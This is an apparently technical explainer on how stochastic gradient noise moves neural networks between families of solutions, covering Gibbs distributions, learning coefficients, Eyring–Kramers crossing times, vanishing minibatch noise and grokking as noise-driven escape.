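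AutoNEB optimizes paths for low loss, not low sharpness, so a flatter path between the same two networks may exist. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may bias which paths they find, though they found similar rises in sharpness on AutoNEB paths and on straight lines. As with loss barriers, one path gives only an upper limit on the smallest rise in sharpness between the two networks. A search that lowered sharpness along with loss could tighten that limit.

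The endpoints also differed only in their random seeds. Di Carlo and colleagues didn't choose them to rely on different cues or test which cues they used. The rise in sharpness might lie between two networks that use the same rule, and a path from a colour network to a shape network might have no rise. One could check this by measuring the Hessian along the curved paths that *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* found between networks that rely on different cues.

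### Solutions that generalize and solutions that overfit

Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that entropic barriers may separate solutions that generalize from those that overfit, which would help explain why long training doesn't usually lead to overfitting. They don't test this.

The closest evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new examples correctly. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, studied one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 67. They estimated the parameter volume at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. On the two tasks the networks could learn, they found no drop in volume between memorizing and generalizing solutions. At low training loss, generalizing solutions had the largest volume.

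This is evidence against an entropic barrier between the two groups, at least in these small networks. An earlier analysis of two-layer networks had found such a barrier, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different architectures and data. Their estimate also combines all networks with the same loss and test accuracy, so it would miss any narrow stretches around individual memorizing networks.

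A network can also stay with one solution for a long time without any barrier. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, followed the same kind of transformer through 10,000 epochs. They trained on the full data set at every step, so minibatch noise could not cause drift. The distance the parameters moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to about 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by the end. During memorization, copies of a network that received slightly different random disturbances stayed close together.

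Chan and colleagues compare this to glass, whose atoms move too slowly to reach a more stable arrangement. Whenever the motion became nearly straight, they randomly swapped about 1% of the parameters within each layer, rejecting swaps that raised the loss too far. The networks generalized much sooner. Adding large random noise to the parameters had a similar effect.

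## Which family would noise favour given unlimited time?

If noise can push a network in every direction and never stops, the network eventually crosses any finite barrier, and later crosses back. Over a long enough time, the share it spends in each solution family does not depend on where it started. Theories of this long-run distribution compare disconnected families, unlike the drift theorems.

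### Equal loss, unequal volume

The simplest case is isotropic noise with very small steps. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the temperature is ε = ησ²/2 (the T of the valley model). The long-run probability density at parameters θ is then proportional to

exp(−L(θ)/ε).

The Gibbs distribution weights each parameter setting by exp(−loss/ε). This factor is 1 at every perfect fit, so perfect fits in different components get equal weight. It falls to 0.37 at a loss of ε and to 0.007 at 5ε. A component's share of the probability therefore depends on the volume of parameters around it whose loss is no more than a few times ε.

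The one-parameter unit passes on cue 1 when w is positive and cue 2 when w is negative. If cue 1 is twice as strong as cue 2, the unit's output on the training example is 2w for positive w and −w for negative w. It fits the example perfectly at w = ½, where the loss has curvature 4, and at w = −1, where the curvature is 1. A barrier of height ½ separates these minima. At low temperature, the probability of being near a minimum is proportional to one over the square root of its curvature, so the network uses the weak cue two thirds of the time and the strong cue one third.

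A family's share of the probability is the sum of the shares of all its components. Reordered copies count too, so a family with more copies gets more probability.

For the Gibbs distribution to exist, the total volume also has to be finite. In the map with two valleys it is infinite, because the valley floors go on forever. Wang and Zhu avoid the problem by letting every parameter wrap around like an angle. Weight decay, which continually pulls the parameters towards zero, also solves it. Larsson shows that weight decay multiplies the weight of each point on the set of minima by a factor that falls off like a bell curve with distance from the origin.

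### What the learning coefficient measures

Let V(s) be the volume of parameters around a component with loss below s. For analytic losses, this volume shrinks as

V(s) ≈ a·s^λ·(log 1/s)^(m−1) as s → 0.

Here λ is the learning coefficient from Larsson's analysis, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and a is a constant. If the loss rises quadratically in k directions and is flat in the others, points with loss below s lie within about √s of the minima in each of the k directions. Their volume is then proportional to s^(k/2), so λ = k/2. A direction in which the loss rises like a fourth power adds only ¼ to λ. The multiplicity is usually 1, but it is 2 for the loss ½u²v², where two lines of minima cross. The most degenerate point of a component determines λ and m for the whole component.

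Wang and Zhu turn this volume into a probability. Summing exp(−L/ε) over the neighbourhood of a component gives the same result as averaging V(εu) over all u > 0 with weight e^(−u). Inserting the volume law gives

mass ≈ a·Γ(λ + 1)·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where the gamma function Γ contributes only a constant factor.

Suppose one component has λ = 1 and another has λ = 1.5, with equal constants and m = 1. At ε = 0.001 the ratio of their masses is 0.001^(−½), or about 32, so the first has 97% of the probability. The ratio is only about 3 at ε = 0.1, and it reaches 1,000 at ε = 10⁻⁶. The component with the smaller λ always has the larger share once the temperature is low enough, but the constants affect how low that is. If the second component had a constant 100 times as large, it would have the larger share until ε fell below 0.0001.

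For typical perfect fits, λ is the same for each family. If the gradients of the n training outputs are linearly independent everywhere on two components, both have n steep directions and λ = n/2. λ can differ only if the Hessian loses rank somewhere. When λ is equal, noise favours the component with more mass. A component's mass is proportional to the integral, over the component, of one over the square root of the product of the steep curvatures, so a large component can outweigh a smaller, flatter one.

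### The Bayesian free energy

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior distribution φ over parameters and reweights it by how well each setting explains the data. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the posterior distribution after n examples is proportional to φ·exp(−nLₙ), where Lₙ is the average loss. This is a Gibbs distribution with ε = 1/n. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes such posteriors for models with degenerate minima.

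Its central formula concerns the free energy of a region, which is minus the logarithm of the region's unnormalized posterior weight. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give it as

F = nLₙ(w*) + λ log n + smaller terms,

where w* is the best fit in the region. For λ = 1 against 1.5 and n = 1,000, the second term differs by 0.5 · 6.9 = 3.45, and e^3.45 is again about 32.

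Because of the first term, this preference depends heavily on an exact tie in the loss. Suppose the component with the smaller λ has a loss 0.001 higher per example. With 1,000 examples, this adds a penalty of 1, less than the 3.45 advantage from its smaller λ, so it is still preferred. With 10,000 examples, the penalty is 10 and the advantage only 4.6. The preference switches at about 4,200 examples, an instance of a Bayesian phase transition.

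*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that "simpler" in this theory means a smaller λ, not fewer parameters, and that the theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning but not directly to SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise calls the connection to SGD conjectural. One difference between the two is that n in the Bayesian theory is the number of examples, while a longer SGD run takes more steps on the same examples.

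Cullen and colleagues separate two questions about grokking: which solution has the higher posterior probability, and when SGD moves from one solution to another. They trained two-layer networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 random seeds. After the networks had memorized the training data, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples increased. This is consistent with a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with smaller λ.

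The formulas from Cullen and colleagues are weaker support for that ranking. For this network, they give the reverse order, with λ between about 2,800 and 27,000 for memorizing solutions and about 81,000 for a generic generalizing one. But these figures aren't comparable, because the memorizing estimate treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also describe the generalizing figure as a reference value that trained networks may fall below.

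In the same runs, the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, followed λ until the networks generalized. After that, λ kept falling while the trace rose. Noise that lowers the trace would have opposed this change, while a posterior weighted towards small λ would have favoured it.

### When the noise varies from place to place

Real gradient noise isn't equally strong everywhere, and this can matter more than volume. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, allow the noise to vary and study SGD itself, with discrete steps. They consider every connected component of critical points, where the gradient is zero, including saddles and maxima as well as minima. For small η, the share of time SGD spends near component i is roughly proportional to

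exp(−Eᵢ/η),

where the energy Eᵢ depends on both the loss and the noise.

They define the energy through the cost of paths. Following gradient flow is free, while moving against it is expensive, especially where the noise is weak. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, a path γ(t) costs

∫ |γ′(t) + ∇L(γ(t))|² / (2σ²) dt.

Let Bᵢⱼ be the smallest action of any path from component i to component j, where a path's action measures how unlikely noise is to push SGD along it. From i, SGD goes to j next with a probability of about exp(−Bᵢⱼ/η). The energy Eᵢ is the smallest total of these B values over any set of moves that connects every other component to i. A component has low energy if it is easy to reach and hard to leave.

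If two minima A and B are joined by a single pass, the energy of A is the minimum action needed to climb out of B, and vice versa. Under uniform noise, a climb of height h requires an action of 2h/σ², so each minimum's energy is 2L/σ² plus a shared constant, in agreement with the Gibbs distribution. Two components at zero loss therefore have the same energy. The theorem can't determine which of them noise favours, because its error factor is itself exponential in 1/η, large enough to hide a volume ratio such as 32.

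Uneven noise can favour the family with the higher loss. Suppose A has loss 0, B has loss 0.2, and the pass between them has loss 0.5, while the noise variance is 4 around A but only 1 around B. The effective barrier to leaving is 2 · 0.5/4 = 0.25 for A and 2 · 0.3/1 = 0.6 for B. In the long run, noise favours B by a factor of exp(0.35/η), or about 1,100 at η = 0.05, although B fits the data worse. Azizian and colleagues prove in general that the favoured component need not be the global minimum. They also show that, when the noise variance grows in proportion to the loss, flatness affects these preferences more than depth, which enters only through a logarithm.

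They illustrate the theorem with the Himmelblau function,

(x₁² + x₂ − 11)² + (x₁ + x₂² − 7)²,

which has four minima, four saddles and one local maximum. They plotted 1,000 samples of SGD, run with a step size of 0.01 for 20,000 iterations, against the predicted density. The function is zero at all four minima, so under uniform noise their energies tie and only volume can separate them. By the curvature rule above, the Gibbs distribution at low temperature gives about 34% to the minimum at (3, 2) and about 16% to the one near (−3.78, −3.28), where the product of the curvatures is largest.

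### Noise that runs out

Azizian and colleagues assume that the loss grows without limit far from the origin, that there are finitely many critical components, and that very large gradient errors are rare. Weight decay helps satisfy the first assumption. They also assume, more restrictively, that the noise has positive variance in every direction at every point.

Under squared loss, minibatch noise vanishes at a perfect fit, so training that reaches one stays there. Each perfect fit is therefore its own long-run distribution, and there's no single answer to which family noise favours.

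The assumption fails everywhere when a network has more parameters (D) than training examples (n). Minibatch noise is a combination of the n example gradients, so at any point it can push the parameters in at most n independent directions out of D. Label noise has the same limit.

Azizian and colleagues also give a formula for how the energy changes as the noise fades. If the noise variance is L + c, for a small constant c, the energy is 2 log(L + c). Climbing from zero loss to a barrier of ½ then raises the energy by about 8 when c = 0.01 and by about 26 when c = 10⁻⁶. This increase grows without bound as c goes to zero.

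Label noise keeps the network moving but doesn't guarantee a Gibbs distribution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that without label noise, the strength of each learned component of the solution collapses to a single value, as it does under plain gradient descent. With label noise, SGD roughly follows a Gibbs distribution at finite times, though the paper suggests that this distribution may also collapse eventually.

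SGD gets stuck in some degenerate regions for a reason unrelated to their volume. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies models with one or two parameters in which the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point, so flat directions get no noise. For example, if the output is u²v and the correct output is zero, the output's derivatives with respect to u and v, 2uv and u², are both zero on the line u = 0, so even a wrong label can't move the parameters.

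In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, runs stopped on a line of this kind, even though no barrier separated them from a more degenerate point where the Bayesian posterior increasingly concentrated. When the line had one steep direction, noise across the line let the runs zigzag to the most degenerate point. With two separate minima, runs escaped from a sharp minimum to a degenerate one if the step size was large enough, but none escaped when both minima were degenerate. So whether SGD matched the posterior depended on the kind of degeneracy as well as the amount.

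If the training schedule shrinks the step size to zero at a suitable rate, SGD settles permanently in one component, and Azizian and colleagues note that which one depends heavily on the starting point. For the same reason, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out, removing the noise and then waiting forever can give a different result from waiting forever and then removing the noise. The drift theorems fix the rescaled training time and let η go to zero, while the long-run theories let time go to infinity first. In the one-parameter example, a run that starts on the strong cue stays there under the drift theorems but spends two thirds of its time on the weak cue under the long-run theories.

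### Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?

The idea that SGD samples from a posterior is older than these results. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that a posterior sample lands in a minimum with probability proportional to that minimum's evidence, or total posterior weight. SGD would do the same if its noise were isotropic and constant across parameter space. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to tune SGD with a constant step size so that its fluctuations approximate a posterior, but only around a single optimum.

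Even there, the step size η makes the variance of SGD larger than the Gibbs variance. According to *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026), the ratio is 1/(1 − ηh/2) in a direction with curvature h, so at ηh = 1 the variance is twice as large.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that training probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian posterior in real networks. Langevin training, which adds isotropic noise, would do so in principle but would need unrealistically long runs. SGD has the additional problem that its density isn't Bayesian on small scales. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, defend a weaker claim. They model SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that its local steady state is a posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for which regions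 the run can reach. If the families are disconnected, that adjustment could determine which one SGD favours.

The main evidence in favour comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and repeated this a million times from random starting points. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. For comparison, they drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior, which is the distribution one would get by choosing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the training data.

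The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. In each sample, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability. For these common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, data sets and optimizers, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size.

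This is good evidence that volume predicts where training ends up, but not that noise had time to sample the landscape. Most of the experiments stopped each run at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, before any long drift or repeated crossing of barriers. Mingard and colleagues interpret the SGD probability as the size of a function's basin of attraction. When they continued training with one optimizer, Adagrad, for 64 epochs after a perfect fit, the agreement was about the same. A simple explanation is that functions with more volume also tend to have larger basins, so a random starting point is more likely to lead to them.

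The experiment also doesn't compare cues, because its test images came from the same source as the training images. In a diagonal data set of coloured shapes, a colour network and a shape network would label every such test image identically, so this method would count them as one function. Comparing the two families would require test images on which colour and shape indicate different labels.

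## How long does noise need to cross a barrier?

Steady noise eventually carries a network over any finite barrier. Whether the network reaches another family of solutions before training ends depends on the barrier's height relative to the temperature, and on whether any noise remains once the network fits its data.

### Two separate families in three parameters

On the ellipse, a connected set of minima joined the two cues, but a second training example can break that connection. Suppose a network has parameters r, u and v, and gives cue 1 the weight w₁ = r·u and cue 2 the weight w₂ = r·v. Its outputs on the two training examples are 2w₁ + w₂, with target 1, and 2w₁w₂, with target 0. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

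The output is 2w₁ + w₂ in the usual case, where the cues agree and cue 1 is twice as strong. The output 2w₁w₂ is wrong whenever the network uses both cues, so a perfect fit requires one of the weights to be zero. The only solutions are (w₁, w₂) = (½, 0), where the network uses cue 1, and (0, 1), where it uses cue 2. If the cues disagree, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output 2w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is +1 in the cue-1 family and −1 in the cue-2 family.

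Within a family, r can still change as long as u or v compensates. The sharpness is 1/r² + 6r² in the cue-1 family, where its minimum is about 4.90, and 1/r² + 9r² in the cue-2 family, where its minimum is 6. The flattest solution of all therefore uses cue 1. But a run that lands in the cue-2 family at r = 1, where the sharpness is 10, drifts down to 6 under label noise and stays there. The drift doesn't change any output, because w₁ and w₂ are the same throughout the family. (Reversing the signs of r, u and v gives a copy of each family with the same outputs.)

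To find the barrier, write a = 2w₁ and b = w₂. The loss becomes

L = ½[(a + b − 1)² + a²b²],

and the families sit at (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every path between them must cross the line a = b, where the loss is ½[(2a − 1)² + a⁴]. This is lowest where a³ + 2a − 1 = 0, at a ≈ 0.453, and its value there is about 0.0255. Some paths through this point never go higher, so the barrier is h ≈ 0.0255. At the pass the network uses both cues, and its outputs are about 0.91 instead of 1 and 0.21 instead of 0.

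### Drift time against crossing time

Now add isotropic noise at temperature ε, and measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Leaving out all constants, drift takes a time of 1/ε and a crossing takes exp(h/ε):

| Temperature ε | Drift time, 1/ε | Crossing time, exp(h/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 160 |
| 0.0025 | 400 | 27,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10¹¹ |

Halving the temperature doubles the drift time but squares the crossing time. At ε = 0.001, drift finishes long before a crossing is at all likely. At ε = 0.005, the two times are about the same, so the run can no longer be treated as confined to one family.

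The rough estimate exp(1/η) for the time to jump leaves out the height of the barrier and the strength of the noise, which both affect that time greatly. If this barrier were ten times as high, the crossing time at ε = 0.005 would be about 10²² instead of 160.

### The Eyring–Kramers law

The missing constant comes from a law that Henry Eyring and Hendrik Kramers developed in the 1930s and 1940s to explain the speed of chemical reactions. Suppose a smooth loss has an isolated minimum A, and the lowest route to another minimum goes over a single pass z. At low temperature, the mean time to get from A to the other minimum is approximately

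(2π/μ) · √(|det H_z| / det H_A) · exp(h/ε).

Here H_A and H_z are the Hessians at the minimum and the pass, det is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, and −μ is the one negative curvature at the pass. The run stays longer if the well is wide (small det H_A), because it has more room to move, or if the pass is narrow (large |det H_z|), because it is less likely to leave through it.

The three-parameter model doesn't quite fit this law, since there is a pass for every value of r. The law applies if we hold r at 1, which leaves only u and v free. The determinant is then 4 at both minima and about −2.15 at the pass, and μ is about 0.338, so the constant in front of the exponential is about 13.6. At ε = 0.0025 this gives a mean crossing time of about 360,000, whereas the exponential alone gives 27,000. With r² held at ⅓, the flattest point of the cue-2 family, the constant rises to about 41.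 Drift towards flatter solutions can therefore make a later crossing slower, even though the barrier stays the same height.

Crossings take equally long in both directions here because the determinants are equal. Under isotropic noise, the parameters therefore spend equal time in each family in the long run, even though the cue-1 family is flatter as measured by the trace.

### When the wells aren't points

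In a network with many parameters, perfect fits usually form connected sets. The Hessian then has zero eigenvalues, so det H_A is zero and the classical formula gives an infinite time. Wang and Zhu prove a replacement formula for two disconnected sets of zero loss, A and B. Either set can have any dimension below that of the whole space and can be singular, for example by crossing itself or by having fewer steep directions at some points than at others.

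Their Theorem 2.3 concerns a run that starts near A, anywhere in the connected region around A where the loss is below h. Let τ be the time at which it first comes within a small fixed distance of B. As ε goes to zero, the ratio between the mean of τ and the following expression tends to 1:

C_A · ε^(λ_A − d/2) · (log 1/ε)^(m_A − 1) · exp(h/ε),

where

C_A = a_A Γ(λ_A + 1) √|det H_z| / (μ (2π)^(d/2 − 1)).

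Here d is the number of parameters. The learning coefficient λ_A, the multiplicity m_A and the constant a_A come from the volume law for near-optimal parameters around A. The quantities h, H_z and μ come from the pass and have the same meanings as before. If A is an isolated minimum with positive curvature in every direction, then λ_A = d/2 and m_A = 1, and the theorem reduces to the classical law.

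The formula is a ratio of the probability mass around A to the capacity of the pass, which measures how easily probability flows over it. The mass is proportional to ε^λ_A, apart from the logarithm. The capacity works like the conductance of a wire, which grows with the wire's cross-section and shrinks with its length:

1. Across the pass there are d − 1 directions in which the loss rises. Noise spreads the run over a width proportional to √ε in each, so the cross-section is proportional to ε^((d−1)/2).
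2. Along the route, the top of the pass has a length proportional to √ε.
3. The noise supplies a conductivity of ε, and the probability of being as high as the pass supplies a factor exp(−h/ε).

Multiplying by the cross-section and conductivity and dividing by the length gives a capacity proportional to ε^(d/2) exp(−h/ε). Dividing the mass by this capacity gives the theorem's powers of ε.

The capacity is the same in both directions, so the mean times from A to B and from B to A have the same ratio as the masses of wells A and B. Noise favours the family with more volume because runs leave that family more slowly.

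A smaller λ_A also means a longer stay. If two wells differ only in that one has a λ smaller by ½, the run stays about 32 times longer in that well at ε = 0.001, as if its barrier were about 0.0035 higher. With many flat directions, this effect can exceed that of the barrier itself. If a smooth well has 100 flat directions and the pass is steep in all of them, the power of ε contributes a factor of 10¹⁵⁰ at ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, compared with only 10¹¹ from the climb in the three-parameter model. Most of the waiting would then come from the difficulty of finding a narrow pass, as with an entropic barrier.

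Wang and Zhu also work out an example with two periodic parameters. One well is a circle of minima, and the loss rises quadratically on either side of it except at one point, where the quadratic term vanishes. The other well is an isolated point. The mean time to leave the circle is proportional to ε^(−½) log(1/ε) exp(h/ε), where the factor log(1/ε) comes from the one degenerate point.

### How far the theorem reaches

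Wang and Zhu are interested in how long a learned behaviour lasts. If different wells correspond to different behaviours, noise could switch a network from one behaviour to another long after it has reached a low loss. The question of how long this takes came from Math for AI Safety, an online collection of open problems. A long crossing time is good if the network has learned the intended behaviour, but bad if it relies on a proxy.

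Several of the theorem's conditions are far from ordinary training. The noise must be isotropic and equally strong everywhere, the loss must be analytic, and the parameter space must be finite. The barrier must also have a single pass, z, with no flat directions. More precisely, every lowest path must go through z, and at least one must reach the height h only there.

Symmetries break this last condition. In the three-parameter model, multiplying r by a factor and dividing u and v by it leaves the loss unchanged, which turns the pass into a curve. Every hidden neuron in a ReLU network has the same kind of symmetry. Wang and Zhu list degenerate passes and several competing passes among the open cases.

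The theorem also gives only the mean crossing time. The probability that a run of a given length crosses the barrier depends on the distribution of crossing times. If crossings happened at a constant rate, a run lasting 1% of the mean time would have about a 1% chance of crossing, so a long mean time wouldn't rule out an early crossing in some runs. The theorem describes the limit of low temperature and doesn't bound the error at any particular temperature. Wang and Zhu note that convergence may be slow when the formula contains logarithms.

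### Noise that stops at a perfect fit

Ordinary minibatch training can get stuck at a perfect fit, because the noise vanishes there. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the noise vanishes for any differentiable loss that is never negative on a single example, not just for squared error.

Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type*, analyses what happens near such a point. For squared error, and a network whose outputs change at a bounded rate with its parameters, the variance of minibatch noise is at most proportional to the loss, so the noise fades as the network approaches a perfect fit. If the squared gradient near the minima is also at least a fixed multiple of the loss, a run with small constant steps that gets deep enough into the low-loss region is very likely to stay there. It then converges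 exponentially fast to a perfect fit.

Suppose a model has one parameter, at distance x from a perfect fit, and the loss has curvature 4 for half of the examples and 0 for the rest. Each step on a single random example multiplies x by 1 − 4η or 1, which is 0.6 or 1 when η = 0.1. After 100 steps x has typically shrunk by a factor of about 10¹¹, and no sequence of examples can make it grow. Under isotropic noise, x would keep fluctuating and occasionally become large.

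This requires small steps. With η = 0.9 the factors are −2.6 and 1, so x grows and the run leaves the perfect fit, however close it starts. Full-batch training with the same step size would multiply x by −0.8 at each step and converge. Minibatch sampling can therefore drive a network away from a perfect fit even though the noise is zero at the fit itself. The Eyring–Kramers law doesn't describe this instability of the minimum.

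When two families of solutions both have zero loss and the steps are small, the choice between them becomes permanent very early. Once the run is close enough to a perfect fit in one family, minibatch noise will probably never move it to the other. By contrast, noise persists at a local minimum with positive loss, so the run may still escape. Wojtowytsch proves that, under strong assumptions, SGD reaches a perfect fit with probability 1 from any starting point. The proof assumes noise that can produce jumps of any size, so the run always has some chance of landing directly in the low-loss region. Wojtowytsch points out that this chance may be far too small to matter in practice.

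### How much noise is enough?

Minibatch noise in a large network pushes in relatively few directions, but this alone doesn't prevent an escape. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) bounds the mean time that a continuous-time approximation of SGD takes to leave a bounded region. There is no finite bound without noise, but the mean time is finite if the noise has at least a fixed variance in one fixed direction throughout the region. The bound is then exponential in the batch size divided by the step size.

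Their condition fails if the region contains a perfect fit, because minibatch noise vanishes in every direction at a perfect fit. Their bound also counts a run as exiting however it leaves the region, even if it drifts out along a valley floor without crossing a barrier or changing family.

Label noise keeps the network moving even at a perfect fit, but the small-step formula for this jitter can underestimate its size. For linear regression with random Gaussian inputs, Ziyin and colleagues show that larger steps and smaller batches increase the fluctuations beyond what that formula predicts. With one parameter, a batch size of one and a step size of half the inverse curvature, their exact formula gives four times the small-step value. Errors of this size matter when the crossing time is exponential in h/ε. In the three-parameter model, doubling the temperature ε from 0.0025 to 0.005 reduces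 exp(h/ε) from 27,000 to 160.

Even with label noise, a crossing may be impossible. In the map with two valleys, the network outputs uv and the label is 1. Suppose we add label noise of ±0.5. Each small step then moves the output towards either 0.5 or 1.5 without overshooting, so a run that starts at (1, 1) with η = 0.01 keeps its output between those values forever. The run never reaches the other valley, because its output would have to pass through zero. Gaussian label noise is unbounded, so occasional large errors could eventually carry the network across.

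Cross-entropy also leaves some noise, since its loss never reaches zero. But the loss keeps falling during training, and Wojtowytsch's bound on the noise variance falls with it. If the noise becomes ten times weaker while the barrier stays the same, the exponential factor in the crossing time is raised to the tenth power. A run that could cross easily when its loss was moderate may therefore get stuck later, even without a perfect fit. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the outputs from growing indefinitely and the loss from approaching zero.

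### Crossing by a few large jumps

The exponential law applies when a run climbs the barrier through an unlikely series of moderate pushes. If very large pushes are common enough, a single one can carry the run across. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, analyse noise with power-law tails, where the probability of a push larger than s falls roughly as s^(−α). Leaving a basin then takes about 1/η^α steps, where η is the step size, so dividing η by ten multiplies this time by 10^α, whatever the height of the barrier.

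Many training programs use gradient clipping, which shortens any update that exceeds a chosen length b. A run may then need several large jumps in quick succession to get out. If J is the smallest number of jumps of length b that can take it out of the basin, Wang and Rhee find that the escape takes roughly

1/η^(J(α − 1) + 1)

steps. For α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, this is about 32,000 steps when one jump is enough, a million when two are needed and 32 million when three are needed.

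With clipping and small steps, the run spends almost all its time in the basins with the largest J. Wang and Rhee confirmed this on a function of one variable with four minima. Runs with clipped heavy-tailed noise hardly ever visited the two narrow basins, while runs with light-tailed noise stayed trapped near their starting minimum. Clipped runs therefore favor basins that are wide compared with the clipping length. Such a basin can still have high curvature at its minimum, so favoring wide basins isn't the same as favoring a small Hessian trace.

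There is some empirical evidence that real gradient noise has heavy tails, but a power law can hold only over a limited range. A fixed data set has finitely many minibatches, so the noise at any given point has a maximum size, which is zero at a perfect fit. Wang and Rhee propose a training method that enlarges the gradient noise with random heavy-tailed factors and then clips the result, so the heavy-tailed noise is partly artificial. In their experiments, the method led to flatter minima and better test performance than standard SGD, but they didn't test whether the networks changed which cue they relied on.

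### The time to reach any perfect fit

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* that, for a small step size η, SGD takes approximately exp(E/η) steps on average to reach a global minimum. The energy E depends on the starting point, the shape of the loss and the noise. If every local minimum is global, E is zero and the time does not grow exponentially in 1/η.

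They illustrate the result with a function of two variables that has three minima in a row. Each run starts near the middle one, and the global minimum lies on one side. Some runs first fall into the minimum on the other side, which is deeper than the middle one, and take much longer to come back. The mean time to reach the global minimum depends mainly on the climb out of that deeper minimum, not on the pass between the middle and global minima. In 500 runs for each step size, the logarithm of the mean time grew linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one. The individual times formed two groups, roughly matching the direct and indirect routes.

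So a crossing time can depend on wells that don't lie between the start and the target. If a network has many families of solutions, the barrier between the colour family and the shape family may be a poor predictor of the mean time to get from one to the other.

The main theorem doesn't compare families with equal loss, because it measures the time to reach any global minimum. If the colour family and the shape family both have zero loss, reaching either one counts. The appendix allows any chosen set of critical components as the target, which could be the shape family alone. But the result requires every transition between components to have a finite cost and, like the theorem on the long-run distribution, requires noise in every direction at every point. Azizian and colleagues leave perfect fits to future work. They describe their result as an estimate of how long a run takes to get near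 one, after which, according to Wojtowytsch's analysis, the run is trapped.

### Escape as an account of grokking

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the long delay in grokking is the time a network stays trapped behind a barrier before SGD noise carries it across.

They tested this in linear networks with three layers of weights and 170 parameters, trained with a penalty on the squared weights. The data contained two learnable features, one slightly stronger than the other. With a suitable penalty, a network that has learned only the stronger feature is at a local minimum. Learning the weaker feature too would lower the total loss, but growing the necessary weights raises it at first because of the penalty.

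From a random start, the networks learned both features in about 10 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner then put a network in the trapped state by first training it with a stronger penalty. It stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before it abruptly learned the missing feature. A network that started with neither feature learned them one at a time, which took more than 10,000 epochs.

To test the exponential law, they varied the step size from 0.0005 to 0.005 and plotted the logarithm of the escape time against the batch size divided by the step size. The points lay close to a straight line, with R² = 0.991, as the law predicts. From the slope they estimated a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, about fifty times the 0.003 they report for the lowest path.

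They attribute the difference to the many other directions in parameter space. But in the Eyring–Kramers law, curvature in those directions changes the constant in front of the exponential, not the slope. The figure of 0.003 is also doubtful. In their loss formula, the weaker feature contributes about 0.16 at the point they identify as the pass, less than the 0.32 it contributes in the trapped state. The straight line is good evidence that escape times are roughly exponential over this range, but the barrier's height remains unclear.

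In another run, Ersoy and Wiesner trained on only 25 examples with a much weaker penalty, again starting from the trapped state. The training error leveled off well below the test error. After about 1,500 epochs, both fell sharply and the gap nearly closed. This resembles grokking, although a linear network couldn't memorize these noisy examples and its training error never reached zero.

The experiments support noise-driven escape as one possible cause of a long delay. They don't show that it causes grokking in general, because the researchers put the networks in the trap deliberately and a random start avoided it. Grokking also occurs without minibatch noise, as in the transformer experiments of *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), where every step uses the full training set.

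These results also don't carry over directly to two cues that fit equally well. The states in the experiments differ in regularized loss, so the network moves from a worse solution to a better one. The targets are noisy too, so minibatch noise persists on both sides of the barrier. When two families of solutions both have exactly zero loss, the loss favours neither, and minibatch noise disappears when the network reaches either one.

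## When in training is the family chosen, and by what?

On the ellipse of minima, a run settled on the strong cue in fewer than 200 steps, long before drift had any visible effect. Image classifiers also seem to settle early, although most of the evidence is about which region of parameter space a run ends in, not which cue the classifier uses.

### Switching off the noise

Yang and colleagues found a way to tell which valley a run is in at any point in training. They trained a small network on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, with batches of 50 and a step size of 0.05. At many checkpoints, they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent. Without minibatch noise, the copy descends within the valley it is already in.

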